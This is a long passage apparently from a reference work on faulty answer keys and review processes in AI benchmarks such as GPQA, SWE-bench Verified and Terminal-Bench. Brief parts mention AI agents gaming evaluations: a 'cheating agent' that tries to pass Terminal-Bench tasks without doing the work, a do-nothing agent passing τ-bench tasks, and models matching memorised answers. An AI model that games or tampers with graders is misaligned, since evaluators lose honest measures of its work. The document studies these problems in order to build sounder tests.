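Benchmark makers often reuse questions from older tests, and wrong answer keys can carry over with them. Gema and colleagues found that some of MMLU's errors persist in MMLU-Pro, a harder test that reuses many of its questions. JudgeBench, which measures how well a model can pick the better of two answers, takes the keys for its knowledge questions from MMLU-Pro. Land and Bikel's method flagged 14 of 97 items in that part of JudgeBench, and they traced some of the errors back to MMLU-Pro's keys. A mistake by a student copying a quiz question for MMLU could therefore affect all three benchmarks.

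Copying an item can also multiply an error. RM-Bench, a test for reward models, makes several variants of each item by pairing answers in different styles. In one item, a user asks how to beat his wife at checkers. Both candidate answers refuse to help, as if he had asked about violence, yet the benchmark counts one of them as correct. This item appears in nine variants, so a single error can raise or lower a model's score by up to nine points.

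MMLU-Redux publishes the type of each fault and often a suggested answer, but it keeps the original answer keys, and users have to filter out the faulty questions themselves. A derived benchmark could store an identifier for each source question and check regularly for corrections, much as GBIF receives updated identifications from iNaturalist.

### When models make the same mistake

All of these methods treat agreement among models on a different answer as evidence that the key is wrong. But models learn from similar text, so they may have learned the same misconception.

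Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, measured how often three fairly small models gave the same wrong answers on MMStar, a set of 1,500 multiple-choice questions about images. When two of the models both missed a question, they chose the same wrong option in 64% to 74% of cases. The researchers then shuffled the questions so that they were comparing the two models' answers to different questions. The figure fell to 26% or 27%, about what random choices among four letters would give.

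Wrong keys explain some of this agreement, because two models that both answer correctly when the key is wrong are counted as making the same mistake. But wrong keys would have to be very common to explain most of it. The three models unanimously disagreed with the key on 134 questions, or 8.9% of the test, and Degtiarev and colleagues describe these only as candidates for people to check.

Whether shared mistakes matter depends on how often they happen on sound questions. Let *w* be the share of questions with a wrong key, *v* the chance that all models agree against a wrong key, and *u* the chance that they all agree against a right one. Then:

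**precision = wv / (wv + (1 − w)u)**

Suppose that 3% of keys are wrong and the models unanimously oppose 40% of those, roughly as on MMLU.

| Sound questions on which all models give the same wrong answer (*u*) | Precision |
|---|---|
| 0.05% | 96% |
| 1% | 55% |
| 10% | 11% |

In Yue and Vance's study, twelve strong models all gave the same wrong answer to at most six of about 5,250 sound questions, or about 0.1%. Such models rarely all make the same mistake on an exam they have nearly solved, so the rule works very well there.

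This method works much less well on harder tests. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) examined medical questions on which eight candidate answers all agreed. On MedQA, which uses medical licensing exam questions, 13% of the unanimous answers differed from the key. On MedXpertQA, a much harder test, 79% did. About 23% of all MedXpertQA questions had a unanimous answer that contradicted the key, and it is hard to believe that so many keys are wrong. Stronger models would presumably make fewer shared mistakes, but the same problem should appear on tests that are hard enough for them.

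The medical audit in *From Small to Large* falls between these extremes. On 94 of the questions that all twelve models had missed, at least eight models gave the same answer. The two AI reviewers rejected the key in 59 of those cases, or 63%. In 45 of them, the second reviewer gave the same answer as those models.

The curve method has the same weakness. Land and Bikel assumed that the keys to 165 graduate-level science questions were right, but their program flagged six of them. On those six, weak models seemed to guess, while strong ones chose the same tempting wrong option. You can't tell this pattern from a wrong key by the answers alone, so someone still has to decide what to do with each flagged item.

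These methods also work poorly on questions with only two possible answers, because any two models that are wrong must give the same wrong answer. *Hard or Mislabeled?* includes a test on questions about photographs, with ten people's answers to each question. The official answer counted as disputed if four or fewer of the ten had given it. Among questions with short answers other than a number or yes or no, 34% had disputed answers, compared with 79% of the ones that every model failed. For yes-or-no questions, the figures were 0.2% and 1%.

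An organiser can reduce shared mistakes by choosing models from different companies and keeping them from seeing one another's answers. *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal* (2026) tested what happens when models discuss medical questions before giving a final answer. In one comparison, discussion raised the share of questions with a unanimous answer from 72% to 95%, but it also raised the share with a unanimous wrong answer from 15% to 26%.

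Asking the models again can help sort the flags. In *Unanimously Wrong*, a program searched for evidence against each unanimous answer, then asked the models the same question with that evidence included. The majority changed its answer in 14% to 27% of cases where it had been wrong, but in only 3% to 6% where it had been right. An answer that changes is therefore more likely to have been a shared mistake. But most of the wrong answers didn't change either, so an organiser can't treat an unchanged answer as proof that the key is wrong.

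## BIG-bench and later open repositories: tasks contributed through templates

The students who assembled MMLU copied most of its questions from the web, and introduced many of its errors while copying. Organisers can avoid that step by asking contributors to write new items directly into a template, a structured file with set fields for the question, the answer key, the grading rule and a description. The contributor usually submits the file as a pull request, a proposal to change a shared code repository. A program tests the file, other people comment on it, and one of the repository's maintainers accepts or rejects it.

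### One task in BIG-bench

BIG-bench, an early and very large example, collected 204 tasks from 450 authors at 132 institutions (Srivastava, Rastogi and colleagues, 2022, *Beyond the Imitation Game*). Each task is a set of similar items rather than a single question. About 80% of the tasks were files in JSON, a plain-text format that programs can read, and the rest were small programs that queried the model directly.

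One of the tasks is called "object counting". A typical item lists a lettuce, a head of broccoli, an onion, a stalk of celery, two carrots, a garlic and a yam, and asks how many vegetables there are. The key is 8. The template for such a task had these main fields:

| Field | What the contributor enters |
|---|---|
| Name, description, keywords | What the task tests |
| Examples | At least 32 questions, each with one or more accepted answers, such as "8" and "eight" |
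| Metric | How to compare the model's answer with the key, for example by an exact match of the text |
| Canary | A long random code that helps AI companies find the file and keep it out of their training data |

Automatic tests checked that the required fields were present and that the task ran without crashing on a dummy model, which gives meaningless answers. Reviewers then publicly discussed on the pull request whether the task was correct, specific, new and hard for the models of the time, and whether a model could pass it by reproducing a memorized web page. Contributors of accepted tasks became co-authors on the paper.

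None of the automatic tests could check whether garlic counts as a vegetable. A model that treats it as a seasoning answers 7 and gets no credit, and only a reviewer who considers how garlic should be classified will notice the problem with the question.

Researchers included BIG-bench's object counting task in BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of 23 tasks on which earlier models had scored below the average person. Vendrow and colleagues later relabelled part of it for their "platinum" benchmarks. They published their cleaner version separately, so users who don't know about it may download the original file instead.

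OpenAI reported in 2023 that parts of BIG-bench had accidentally ended up in GPT-4's training data despite the canary. *MEGA-Bench* (2024), which had a similar submission process, used a private repository. It also showed contributors how current models did on the tasks so far, which helped people adjust the difficulty and spot bugs in the grading.

### The rules of three later repositories

Contributors to OpenAI Evals, which OpenAI opened to the public in 2023, filled in a simple template. They supplied at least 15 examples, each with a prompt and an ideal answer, and a short file naming one of the standard graders. OpenAI preferred tasks that a person could do but GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 could not, which mildly filtered for difficulty. It stopped accepting graders with custom code, so reviewers mainly had to check data.

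Inspect Evals, from what is now the UK AI Security Institute and two partners, is a repository of community-contributed evaluations (Allaire, *Announcing Inspect Evals*). Contributors wrote code that ran existing benchmarks in a common framework, so a faulty contribution could spoil a sound benchmark. A funding application on Manifund describes users who no longer trusted the code and ran their own checks. Some evaluations crashed, and others failed silently, for example because a model's tools were badly configured.

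Inspect Evals stopped accepting code for new evaluations on 8 May 2026 because, according to its *About the Register*, its maintainers could no longer sustain quality and compatibility in a single package. Contributors now keep the code in their own repository and submit a small file that points to it. Each listing in the register refers to one fixed version of the code, according to the Inspect Evals user guide, so later edits don't reach the register until somebody submits an update. This protects users from unannounced changes, but the register can still point to a faulty version after the contributor has corrected the code.

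Terminal-Bench tests AI agents, models that carry out tasks on a computer, and its template requires the most from contributors. According to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026), each task has four parts: a written instruction, an isolated computing environment, a set of tests that check the result, and a reference solution.

Contributors to Terminal-Bench 3.0 first post an idea and wait for a maintainer to approve it, according to the project's call for tasks. This keeps them from spending days on a task the maintainers don't want. The finished task then goes through automatic checks, an AI judge, trial runs by agents, a reviewer and a senior reviewer.

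| | OpenAI Evals | Inspect Evals | Terminal-Bench 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributor submits | Prompts, ideal answers, choice of grader | A file that points to outside code | Instruction, environment, tests, solution |
| Reference solution | Only the ideal answer | Left to the outside repository | Must pass the tests |
| Trial runs | Contributor tries OpenAI's models | Contributor can attach a report of results | Reference solution, strong agents and a cheating agent |
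| Review | OpenAI staff | Automatic checks and a pull request | Reviewer, then senior reviewer |
| Version number changes when | The evaluation changes | Results stop being comparable, or the task needs to be run differently | Users must rerun, regrade or only update the description |

The last row applies once somebody finds a fault in a task. Inspect Evals' *Task Versioning* gives each task a number and a letter, such as 1-A. If a correction could change scores, the number goes up, for example from 1 to 2, and results from the two versions should not be compared.

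Terminal-Bench has used a more detailed versioning scheme since version 4.0. If the first of three numbers changes, the instructions or the environment have changed, so the agents have to do the tasks again. If only the second changes, the tests are different, but a program can regrade the agents' saved work. If only the third changes, old results remain valid. Rerunning a long agent benchmark can cost thousands of dollars, so maintainers who save the agents' work can afford to correct a grader much more often.

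### What a program can check

A submission program can reject a file with a missing field or an answer in the wrong format, and it can search for near-copies of existing items. *Terminal-Bench-LILT* (2026), a multilingual relative of Terminal-Bench, uses an AI agent to compare each new task with the existing ones, because human reviewers find this comparison tiring.

Two further checks test the grader:

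- **The reference answer must pass.** If it fails, the task may be impossible or the grader may be broken.
- **An empty answer must fail.** If it passes, the grader is giving credit for nothing.

The company Abundant AI requires both checks in *Task Criteria*, its guide for reviewers of such tasks. In Harbor, the software that runs Terminal-Bench, the reference solution is optional, but nobody can run the first check without one.

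Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found that τ-bench, a well-known benchmark in which an agent acts as a customer service worker, failed the second check. Their paper, *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, proposes the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which covers whether a task is solvable only by an agent with the intended skill, whether the grader detects success, and whether the organisers report known problems. They applied it to ten benchmarks, including τ-bench. In some of τ-bench's airline tasks, the customer asks for something that the rules forbid, so the right outcome is an unchanged database. An agent that does nothing also leaves the database unchanged, and it passed 38% of the airline tasks.

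A grader can pass both checks and still be bad. In WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, one question asks how long a journey takes, and the correct answer is 63 minutes. An agent answered "45 + 8 minutes", which is 53 minutes, and the AI model grading it accepted the answer. That grader would presumably have accepted "63 minutes" and rejected a blank. A template could catch more of these faults if it also required a plausible wrong answer, which the grader must reject, and a right answer in a different form, which it must accept. Testing a right answer in a different form would have exposed the PHYBench grader that gave zero to an equivalent expression for the tension in a rope.

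Automatic checks can't establish that the answer key is correct. The invented item at the start of this reference gives 17 × 23 as 381, when the product is 391. Its file is complete, the question is new, and the grader accepts "381" and rejects a blank. The item passes every check because the checks only compare parts of the submission with one another, and the same person wrote all the parts. That's why people also review contributions to LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks, for legal correctness.

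### SWE-bench Verified: when the key is a program

SWE-bench takes both its questions and its tests from real software projects. Each of its 2,294 items starts from a problem reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model is given the report and the code as it was before the repair, and has to change the code to fix the problem. The answer key is a set of tests, some of which fail on the old code and pass after the programmers' own repair, so every item already meets the two conditions in the list above. OpenAI nevertheless found that many items were unfair.

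For SWE-bench Verified, published in August 2024, OpenAI hired 93 developers experienced in Python to review 1,699 randomly chosen items. Three developers separately judged each item. They rated, on a scale from 0 to 3, how well the report specified the problem and whether the tests could reject a valid solution. A rating of 2 or 3 counted as serious. They flagged 38.3% of the items for an unclear problem and 61.1% for unfair tests. OpenAI removed 68.3% of the items because of these and other problems, then chose 500 of the rest for the new benchmark. GPT-4o scored 33.2% on them, compared with 16% on the original benchmark.

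The 68.3% figure is not a good estimate of the share of items that were faulty, because OpenAI used the most severe of the three ratings, so one developer's concern was enough to remove an item. If each developer wrongly flags 10% of sound items, and they do so independently, then the three together will remove 1 − 0.9³ = 27% of the sound items. That loss is acceptable when there are plenty of items to choose from, because the aim is to keep faulty ones out.

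Even this strict rule missed a lot. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the 500 items, which its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4%, or 82 items:

| Fault | Share of the 138 items |
|---|---|
| Tests demand a particular way of writing the solution | 35.5% |
| Tests check for features that the report never mentions | 18.8% |
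| Other | 5.1% |

One example comes from pylint, a program that looks for errors in Python code. The report asks for diagrams that show the type of each variable. Here is how a good solution fails:

1. The model writes code that produces the right diagrams.
2. The test file tries to load a function called `get_annotation`, which the original programmers had added as part of their repair.
3. The report doesn't mention that name, so the model's code has no such function.
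4. Python stops with an error before it runs any test, and the grader records a failure.

The 82 faulty items are 16.4% of the full benchmark, but the true share may be higher because the engineers did not audit the other 362 items. The 59.4% rate applies only to items that a strong model found difficult, where faulty items are concentrated, as in ImageNet. OpenAI also found that leading models could reproduce some of the original repairs from memory. A model that names its function `get_annotation` without being told to may have seen the answer, so success on a faulty item can be a sign of memorization. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other companies to do the same.

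Tests can also be too lenient. Zhu and colleagues list SWE-bench Verified among the benchmarks with too few tests, which lets some wrong repairs pass. An organiser who loosens a test to accept more correct answers therefore has to check that it still rejects wrong ones.

### How many faults get past the reviewers

Most open repositories reject a large share of submissions. *SkillsBench* (2026) reports that 87 of 400 submissions, from 142 contributors, passed automatic checks and review by maintainers. In *AcademiClaw* (2026), students submitted 230 tasks that at least one AI agent had failed, and expert reviewers kept 80. Reviewers for Terminal-Bench-LILT rejected only about 25% of the tasks they saw, all of which had passed the automatic checks.

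A high rejection rate doesn't show that the accepted tasks are sound. Terminal-Bench provides better evidence, because its maintainers have kept looking for faults after each release. They were unhappy with the checking in version 1.0 (Terminal-Bench, 2025). One task asked the agent to download a YouTube video, but YouTube kept changing its defences against automatic downloads, so a solution that worked one day could fail the next. For version 2.0, people and language models extensively checked every task.

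Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, then audited version 2.0 with automatic checks and an AI judge, and found faults in 28 of its 89 tasks, or 31%. Terminal-Bench (2026) describes three kinds of fault. In nine tasks, something on the internet that the task relied on had changed. Eight gave the agent too little time or computing power for at least one valid approach. Others had instructions that didn't match their tests. One of these told the agent to speed up a database query and answer in PostgreSQL, but its tests were written for Spark SQL, a different dialect. An agent that followed the instructions could fail, even though a reference solution written to suit the tests would pass.

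Many of the 28 corrections started with user reports. The AI company Z.AI, which had made its own corrected version, contributed to 11. After the corrections, scores rose by up to 12 percentage points, but the order of the 19 agents hardly changed (the correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.958, where 1 means an identical order).

Version 3.0 had stricter review. According to Terminal-Bench, a cheating agent tried to pass each task without doing the work, and the grader ran in a separate environment that the agent could not tamper with. People also read the records of failed runs. A task stayed in only if the agent failed for lack of ability, not because of unclear instructions or a broken environment, according to *TERMINAL-BENCH 3.0* (Romero Calvo, He and colleagues, 2026), an account by Scale AI, the company that contributed the most tasks. Checking the reason for failure is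 a sensible addition to a difficulty filter, which does not separate these causes of failure.

The maintainers fixed 19 tasks for version 4.0 and removed eight from a benchmark that had started with 74. They removed two of the eight for unresolved quality or compatibility problems, and the other six because models always solved them, refused to attempt them, or could look them up online. About a quarter of the tasks therefore needed a correction soon after release, although some corrections were for unreliable environments rather than wrong tests. The rates for 2.0 and 3.0 are not directly comparable, because the later tasks were longer and more complicated and the maintainers may have searched harder for problems.

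### BenchMarker: nineteen rules for multiple-choice questions

A multiple-choice question has no environment that can break, but it can still be badly written. Teachers have had rules for this for decades. Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *BenchMarker*, turned 19 of them into instructions for AI judges, each with a definition and six examples. The rules fall into a few groups:

- **Clarity.** The question should state one clear problem, without vague terms or irrelevant details.
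- **Answer options.** Exactly one option should be best, and the wrong ones should be plausible. A question that asks for a probability should not offer 1.5.
- **Giveaways.** The right answer should not stand out because of its grammar, its length or a word it shares with the question.
- **Format.** Numbers should be in ascending order, and the options should not include "all of the above" or "none of the above".

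Balepur and colleagues ran the judges on up to 1,000 questions from each of 12 benchmarks. In education research, a question that breaks two or more of these rules counts as unacceptable.

| Who wrote the questions | Benchmarks | Questions that break at least two rules |
|---|---|---|
| Authors of student exams | SAT, ARC, AQuA, MMLU | 25% to 64% |
| Crowd workers | OpenBookQA, PIQA, SocialIQA, CommonsenseQA, QASC | 90% to 97% |
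| Experts with AI models | SuperGPQA | 77% |
| Researchers | TruthfulQA | 97% |
| AI models | HellaSwag | 100% |

These percentages measure rule violations, not errors in answer keys. A question can have its numbers out of order and still have a correct key. The violation that comes closest to making a question faulty is breaking the rule that there must be exactly one best answer. The judges reported this violation in about 8% of the exam questions and 30% of the others. In one question from the second group, the reader has to name a place to get something made of wool that can't be worn, and both "fabric store" and "clothing factory" are defensible.

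To test the judges, Balepur and colleagues compared them with 8,042 human judgments. About half of these were existing labels on student exam questions, and the researchers made the rest themselves. BenchMarker also looks for questions that are already online and for shortcuts, which are clues that let a model find the answer from the options alone. These are the scores of the best general-purpose model for each job:

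| What the judge decides | Human judgments | Accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the question online? | 229 | 71% | 0.44 |
| Does it have a shortcut? | 271 | 82% | 0.61 |
| Does it break a given writing rule? (AI benchmarks) | 3,419 | 82% | 0.53 |
| Does it break a given writing rule? (student exams) | 4,123 | 86% | 0.33 |

The last row has the highest accuracy and the lowest kappa. Only about 7% of those human judgments found a violation, so a judge that approved everything would have been right about 93% of the time. The published scores imply that the model's precision was about 30% on student exams and about 65% on the AI benchmarks, with recall of 60% to 70% on both. Balepur and colleagues improved on this by choosing the best model for each rule, although they chose and evaluated it on the same data.

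False alarms also add up when there are 19 rules. Suppose that a judge wrongly reports a violation 5% of the time, independently for each rule. A flawless question will appear to break at least two rules with this probability:

**1 − 0.95¹⁹ − 19 × 0.05 × 0.95¹⁸ = 25%**

That is the rate reported for the SAT, so its questions may be nearly free of these flaws. The judges thought that 10% of MMLU questions lacked a single best answer, compared with about 2% in the hand check for MMLU-Redux. False alarms alone cannot explain the gap between exams and crowd-written questions, but the exact percentages are unreliable.

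Corrected questions need the same checks as new ones, and the same judges can show whether a repair has introduced flaws. For MMLU-Pro, a language model wrote extra wrong options for many MMLU questions. According to the judges, the share of questions without a single best answer rose from 10% to 22%. For example, one question asks how much an atomic number changes, and the answer key says "zero". The model added "does not change" as a wrong option, although it is also correct. Balepur and colleagues also asked three newer models to rewrite faulty questions from TruthfulQA, and each model introduced a new flaw in more than half of them.

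### A trial of four ways to guide question writers

Crowd workers might write better questions if organisers guided them. Nangia, Sugawara and colleagues (2021), in *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol for Difficult NLU Data*, tested this in a randomised trial. They assigned workers on Mechanical Turk to one of four groups, all of which wrote multiple-choice questions about short passages:

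- **Baseline.** Workers received instructions and examples.
- **Justification.** Workers also wrote one to three sentences on how to reach the answer and what made the question hard.
- **Expert feedback.** Workers took a tutorial and then wrote questions in three practice rounds. After each round, experts graded a sample and sent comments, and only the better writers continued.
- **Crowd feedback.** This group had the same training, but other workers took over most of the grading after the first round.

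Other workers then answered the questions. The researchers discarded a question if no answer had a majority or if most people called the question invalid. They measured difficulty as the gap in accuracy between people and an AI model, using only questions on which the human answers were unanimous. The table gives this gap for two models of the time.

| Group | Questions | Discarded | Gap, RoBERTa | Gap, UnifiedQA | Cost per question |
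|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1,558 | 4.2% | 7.0 points | 2.9 points | $1.75 |
| Justification | 1,534 | 6.3% | 5.5 points | 2.9 points | $2.00 |
| Crowd feedback | 1,600 | 3.5% | 9.7 points | 1.4 points | $5.00 |
| Expert feedback | 1,580 | 5.1% | 13.9 points | 6.7 points | $3.76 |

Expert feedback roughly doubled the gap for both models. Crowd feedback cost more and gave mixed results, probably because the workers' grades were unreliable. Agreement among the experts was 0.65 on a scale similar to kappa, but only 0.33 among the workers.

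Written justifications made no clear difference. Nangia and colleagues read 100 of them and found that 48 were copies or near-copies of others. Nearly all of those 48 were empty remarks, such as that the question requires deep knowledge. Most of the rest were good. Workers had no particular reason to take care, since nobody rejected a question for a poor justification. A rationale field in a template could easily collect similar empty remarks unless a reviewer reads it and can send the item back.

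The trial provides less evidence about wrong answer keys than about difficulty. Expert feedback did not lower the share of discarded questions, and the difference between 4.2% and 5.1% could easily be chance. Among questions that ten people had answered, agreement was unanimous on 58% in the expert group and 71% in the baseline group. Some of that disagreement must come from harder questions, though ambiguous ones may also contribute. An organiser who trains contributors to write harder items should therefore expect to need at least as much checking afterwards.

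Expert feedback is also hard to offer to a large pool. It took about half an hour of expert time per worker, so 1,000 contributors would need about 500 hours. That time is well spent if the same people go on to write many questions, as they did in the trial, but not if most submit one or two items and leave.

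## GPQA: paying experts to answer each other's questions

In the trial by Nangia and colleagues, expert feedback helped crowd workers write harder questions but did not establish whether their answer keys were right. David Rein and seven colleagues addressed that problem in GPQA ("Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A", 2023), a test in biology, physics and chemistry, by paying specialists to answer one another's questions without seeing the key. Each question has four options, and a skilled person from another field is supposed to get it wrong even with full access to the web.

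Every question went through the same steps:

1. A specialist writes the question, the options and an explanation of the answer.
2. Another specialist in the field answers it without the key, then sees the writer's answer and comments on the question.
3. The writer revises the question.
4. A third specialist answers the revised version, again without the key.
5. Three skilled people from outside the field try it, with free use of the web.

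In an essay on NYU's website, one of GPQA's makers gives a rough budget of 30 minutes to write a question, 15 minutes for each specialist who answers it and 20 minutes for each non-expert, or two hours of paid time per question. Pay averaged almost $100 an hour. The project cost about $120,000, not counting the author's salary.

The specialists have to answer before they see the key because another person's answer is hard to ignore. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports signs of this among clinicians who answered exam questions while seeing an AI model's answers, 80% of which were wrong according to the exam's key. One clinician answered all the questions, at first agreeing with the model 69% of the time and with the key 46% of the time. After the researchers disclosed the model's poor record, both figures were 58% on the remaining questions. The other clinicians,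 who divided the same questions among themselves, showed no such change, so the effect may depend on the person.

### What the bonuses reward

GPQA offered its non-experts large bonuses for right answers. Without a bonus, a non-expert might give up after a minute, and the question would look Google-proof even though nobody had really tried to look up the answer. The non-experts spent an average of over 35 minutes per question and got only 34% right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

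A bonus for writers needs more conditions, because a writer who is paid whenever people fail can earn the money with a wrong key. *QuALITY* (2021), an earlier test of reading comprehension, describes a scheme that deals with this. Writers got $12.50 per passage, plus $1.20 for each question that met all of these conditions:

| Condition | What it rewards |
|---|---|
| Most validators agree with the writer's key | Checking the key |
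| Most validators call the question answerable and unambiguous | Clear wording |
| Most people who answer under time pressure get it wrong | Difficulty |

A wrong key helps with the last condition but usually fails the first, so it costs the writer the bonus.

The people who answer the questions also need a reason to try hard. *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (2024) describes a base payment of $3 to $6 per question. People who got at least 80% right received a bonus equal to the base payment for each right answer, and those who got between 60% and 80% right received half that bonus. At a base of $5, someone who answers ten questions earns $50 with five right, $67.50 with seven and $90 with eight.

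Such a bonus rewards effort but discourages honesty about bad questions. A validator who is sure that the answer is C, but suspects that the writer mistakenly chose B, can expect to earn more by answering B, because the bonus depends on matching the key. The faulty question then looks sound. Organisers can reduce this problem by asking for a separate verdict on the question, as in *QuALITY*, so that the validator can guess the intended answer and still report the fault. They could also pay a bonus for each report that another specialist confirms, to compensate people for the time it takes to explain a fault, though paying for every report would invite false alarms.

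### Sorting the experts' mistakes

Across all the questions that GPQA collected, specialists matched the writer's key 65% of the time. Some of the other 35% must be ordinary mistakes on good questions, so the makers read through the specialists' responses. In a quarter of the disagreements, the specialist said or described how they had gone wrong. Counting those cases as agreement gives:

**65% + 0.25 × 35% ≈ 74%**

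This is the makers' estimate of the share of questions with an objective answer, and it leaves up to 26% that may be faulty. (*Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes the 74% as accuracy after discounting flawed questions, but it was the experts' own mistakes that the makers discounted.)

A specialist's admission of a mistake is weaker evidence that a question is sound than it seems. One physics question refers to the "Kraus operators" of a quantum state. Kraus operators are matrices that describe how a process, such as noise, changes a state, so a state has none of its own. The first specialist to check the question did not object to the wording. "I made a careless mistake, indeed," the specialist wrote, adding that the right option could be found by elimination. The second specialist spotted the bad wording and gave references, but the error remained because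 questions could be revised only once, after the first check. The NYU essay also mentions an error in a formula, though a physicist told the essay's author that the answer in the key was still recognisably the right one.

### The Diamond subset

Most published scores are for GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. A question qualifies if most of the non-experts got it wrong and either both specialists matched the answer key, or one did and the other made a demonstrable mistake.

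Later papers often leave out the second possibility, but it matters. According to LabIndex, a website that tracks AI benchmarks, specialists' accuracy on Diamond was 81.3%, whereas it would be 100% if both had always been right. If the figure is an average over both specialists, one of them must have answered incorrectly on about 37% of the questions (2 × 18.7%), or some 74 of the 198.

### Why neither a match nor a miss is proof

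Suppose that 750 of 1,000 questions are sound and 250 are faulty. Specialists match the key on 80% of the sound questions and 20% of the faulty ones, which gives an average of 65%, as in GPQA. Two specialists answer each question independently:

| | Sound questions | Faulty questions | Share faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both match the key | 480 | 10 | 2% |
| One matches | 240 | 80 | 25% |
| Neither matches | 30 | 160 | 84% |

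Each specialist disagrees with the answer key on 350 questions, and 150 of these (43%) are sound. Of the questions where both disagree with the key, about one in six is still sound. Recchia and colleagues had this problem with 97 of their 319 medical questions. Neither clinician chose the key's answer, and the researchers could not tell whether the clinicians were wrong, the key was wrong, or British and American practice differed.

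The ten faulty questions in the first row are cases where both specialists guessed the key or made the same mistake as the writer. The figure of ten holds only if the specialists make mistakes independently. If 50 of the faulty questions repeated an error that everyone in the field had learned, both specialists would match the key on all 50. The first row would then contain 58 faulty questions, or 11%.

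Suppose specialists admit a mistake in half of their misses on sound questions and, out of deference to the writer, in a tenth of their misses on faulty ones. Diamond's rule would then add 120 sound questions and 8 faulty ones from the middle row, for a total of 600 sound and 18 faulty. The share of faulty questions would fall from 25% to about 3%.

With these rates, GPQA's method estimates that 74.5% of questions are objective. This is close to the true share of 75% only because two errors happen to nearly cancel. For every 1,000 answers, the method wrongly counts 70 answers to faulty questions as evidence of objectivity and wrongly discounts 75 answers to sound ones. With other rates, the errors would not cancel, so GPQA's figure of 74% could be too high or too low.

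Requiring non-experts to fail pushes the share of faulty questions back up, since non-experts rarely match a wrong answer key. If each non-expert matches the key on 40% of sound questions and 25% of faulty ones, the faulty share rises from 2.9% to 3.8%. The increase is small because the specialists have already removed most of the faulty questions. When a difficulty filter was applied to ImageNet without such a check, 61% of the pictures it kept had wrong labels.

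Multiple choice also makes it easier for an expert to match the writer's answer by eliminating the other options. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that the average accuracy of 11 AI models on Diamond questions fell from 66% to 51% when they couldn't see the options. Without the options, all 18 models tested were wrong on 10 of 79 questions, which almost never happened when they could see them. The exact drop is uncertain because some questions may make little sense without their options and AI models graded the answers. Still, a specialist who works out the writer's answer without seeing any options provides stronger evidence that the answer key is correct than one who picks it from four.

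### Later checks of Diamond

Recchia and colleagues had 20 specialists, 17 with PhDs, review Diamond with a worked solution to each question. The 165 graduate-level science questions that Land and Bikel's program screened also came from Diamond. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) used seven AI models' answers to flag suspicious questions. *Humanity's Last Hallucination* (2026), a report by an independent researcher, relied heavily on AI models to judge the questions.

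| Check | Questions in doubt |
|---|---|
| Recchia and colleagues | 7 of 198 (3.5%) |
| Land and Bikel | 6 of 165 (3.6%) |
| Wang and colleagues | 4 of 198 (2%) |
| Estimate that LabIndex attributes to the research group Epoch AI | about 8% |
| *Humanity's Last Hallucination* | at least 26% |

Wang and colleagues checked three of their four doubtful questions by hand in October 2026 and found independent evidence that the key was wrong in only one. Another was ambiguous, and the third listed the same wrong option twice, which leaves the key right but raises the chance of guessing it from one in four to one in three. All seven models had agreed on an answer other than the key for two of the four questions, the one with the wrong key and the one the researchers didn't check by hand.

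Land and Bikel left their six questions unresolved because judging them requires a specialist. Their program flagged 3.6% of Diamond questions, slightly less than the 4.6% of items it flagged overall.

The count by Recchia and colleagues is the best of these, since specialists looked at every question. It may be too low, because the specialists saw a solution supporting the answer key and could have deferred to it. It may also include sound questions that a specialist got wrong. For several of the seven, one of GPQA's original validators had doubted the answer, so rereading the validators' comments before release could have caught them.

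The 26% figure is hard to believe if it refers to keys that a knowledgeable person would reject. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* lists a top score of 96.3%, by GPT-6 Astra. If 26% of the keys were wrong, a model that answered every sound question correctly would still have to match 86% of the wrong keys to score that high. A model could do this if it had memorised the published answers, or if most of the faults were slips that leave the intended answer obvious, like the wording about Kraus operators. The report is also inconsistent about Humanity's Last Exam, giving the lower bound on the error rate as 47% in one place and 58% in another.

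### Can a test with many mistakes still be useful?

The NYU essay estimates that up to about a third of the full set may contain mistakes, but argues that the set can still measure progress. It proposes treating the experts' 74% agreement as a ceiling. A rising score below that level means that models are getting better at science, provided that they learn to answer the sound questions first. Once scores pass 74%, models are increasingly learning to predict the writers' mistakes.

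Faulty questions don't make a benchmark useless, but the ceiling they put on scores is less sharp than this argument implies. Suppose 26% of the questions are faulty, and a model matches the key on 30% of those and gets 90% of the sound questions right. It scores 0.74 × 90% + 0.26 × 30% = 74%, which is the ceiling, yet it still misses a tenth of the sound questions. Learning to answer those would raise its score to 82%, and anyone who ignored differences above 74% would miss that progress. A different model could gain the same eight points without knowing any more science, by matching the key on 60% of the faulty questions instead of 30%, so the score alone isn't enough to tell which kind of gain a model has made.

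Diamond has fewer faults, and its history mostly supports the essay. GPT-4 scored 39% when the benchmark came out, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*, so models have since gained 57 points. A few faulty questions could not have produced a rise that large, although memorised answers may have contributed. By May 2026, Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* credited GPQA with "remarkable staying power" but called it clearly saturated. Artificial Analysis puts Gemini 3.8 Flash one percentage point behind GPT-6 Astra, a gap of two questions. Recchia and colleagues marked more questions than that, seven, as unreliable.

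## Humanity's Last Exam: a prize for questions that models fail

In GPQA, about three-quarters of the paid time went to people who answered the questions. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) instead offered question writers $500,000 in prizes, on condition that leading AI models got their questions wrong.

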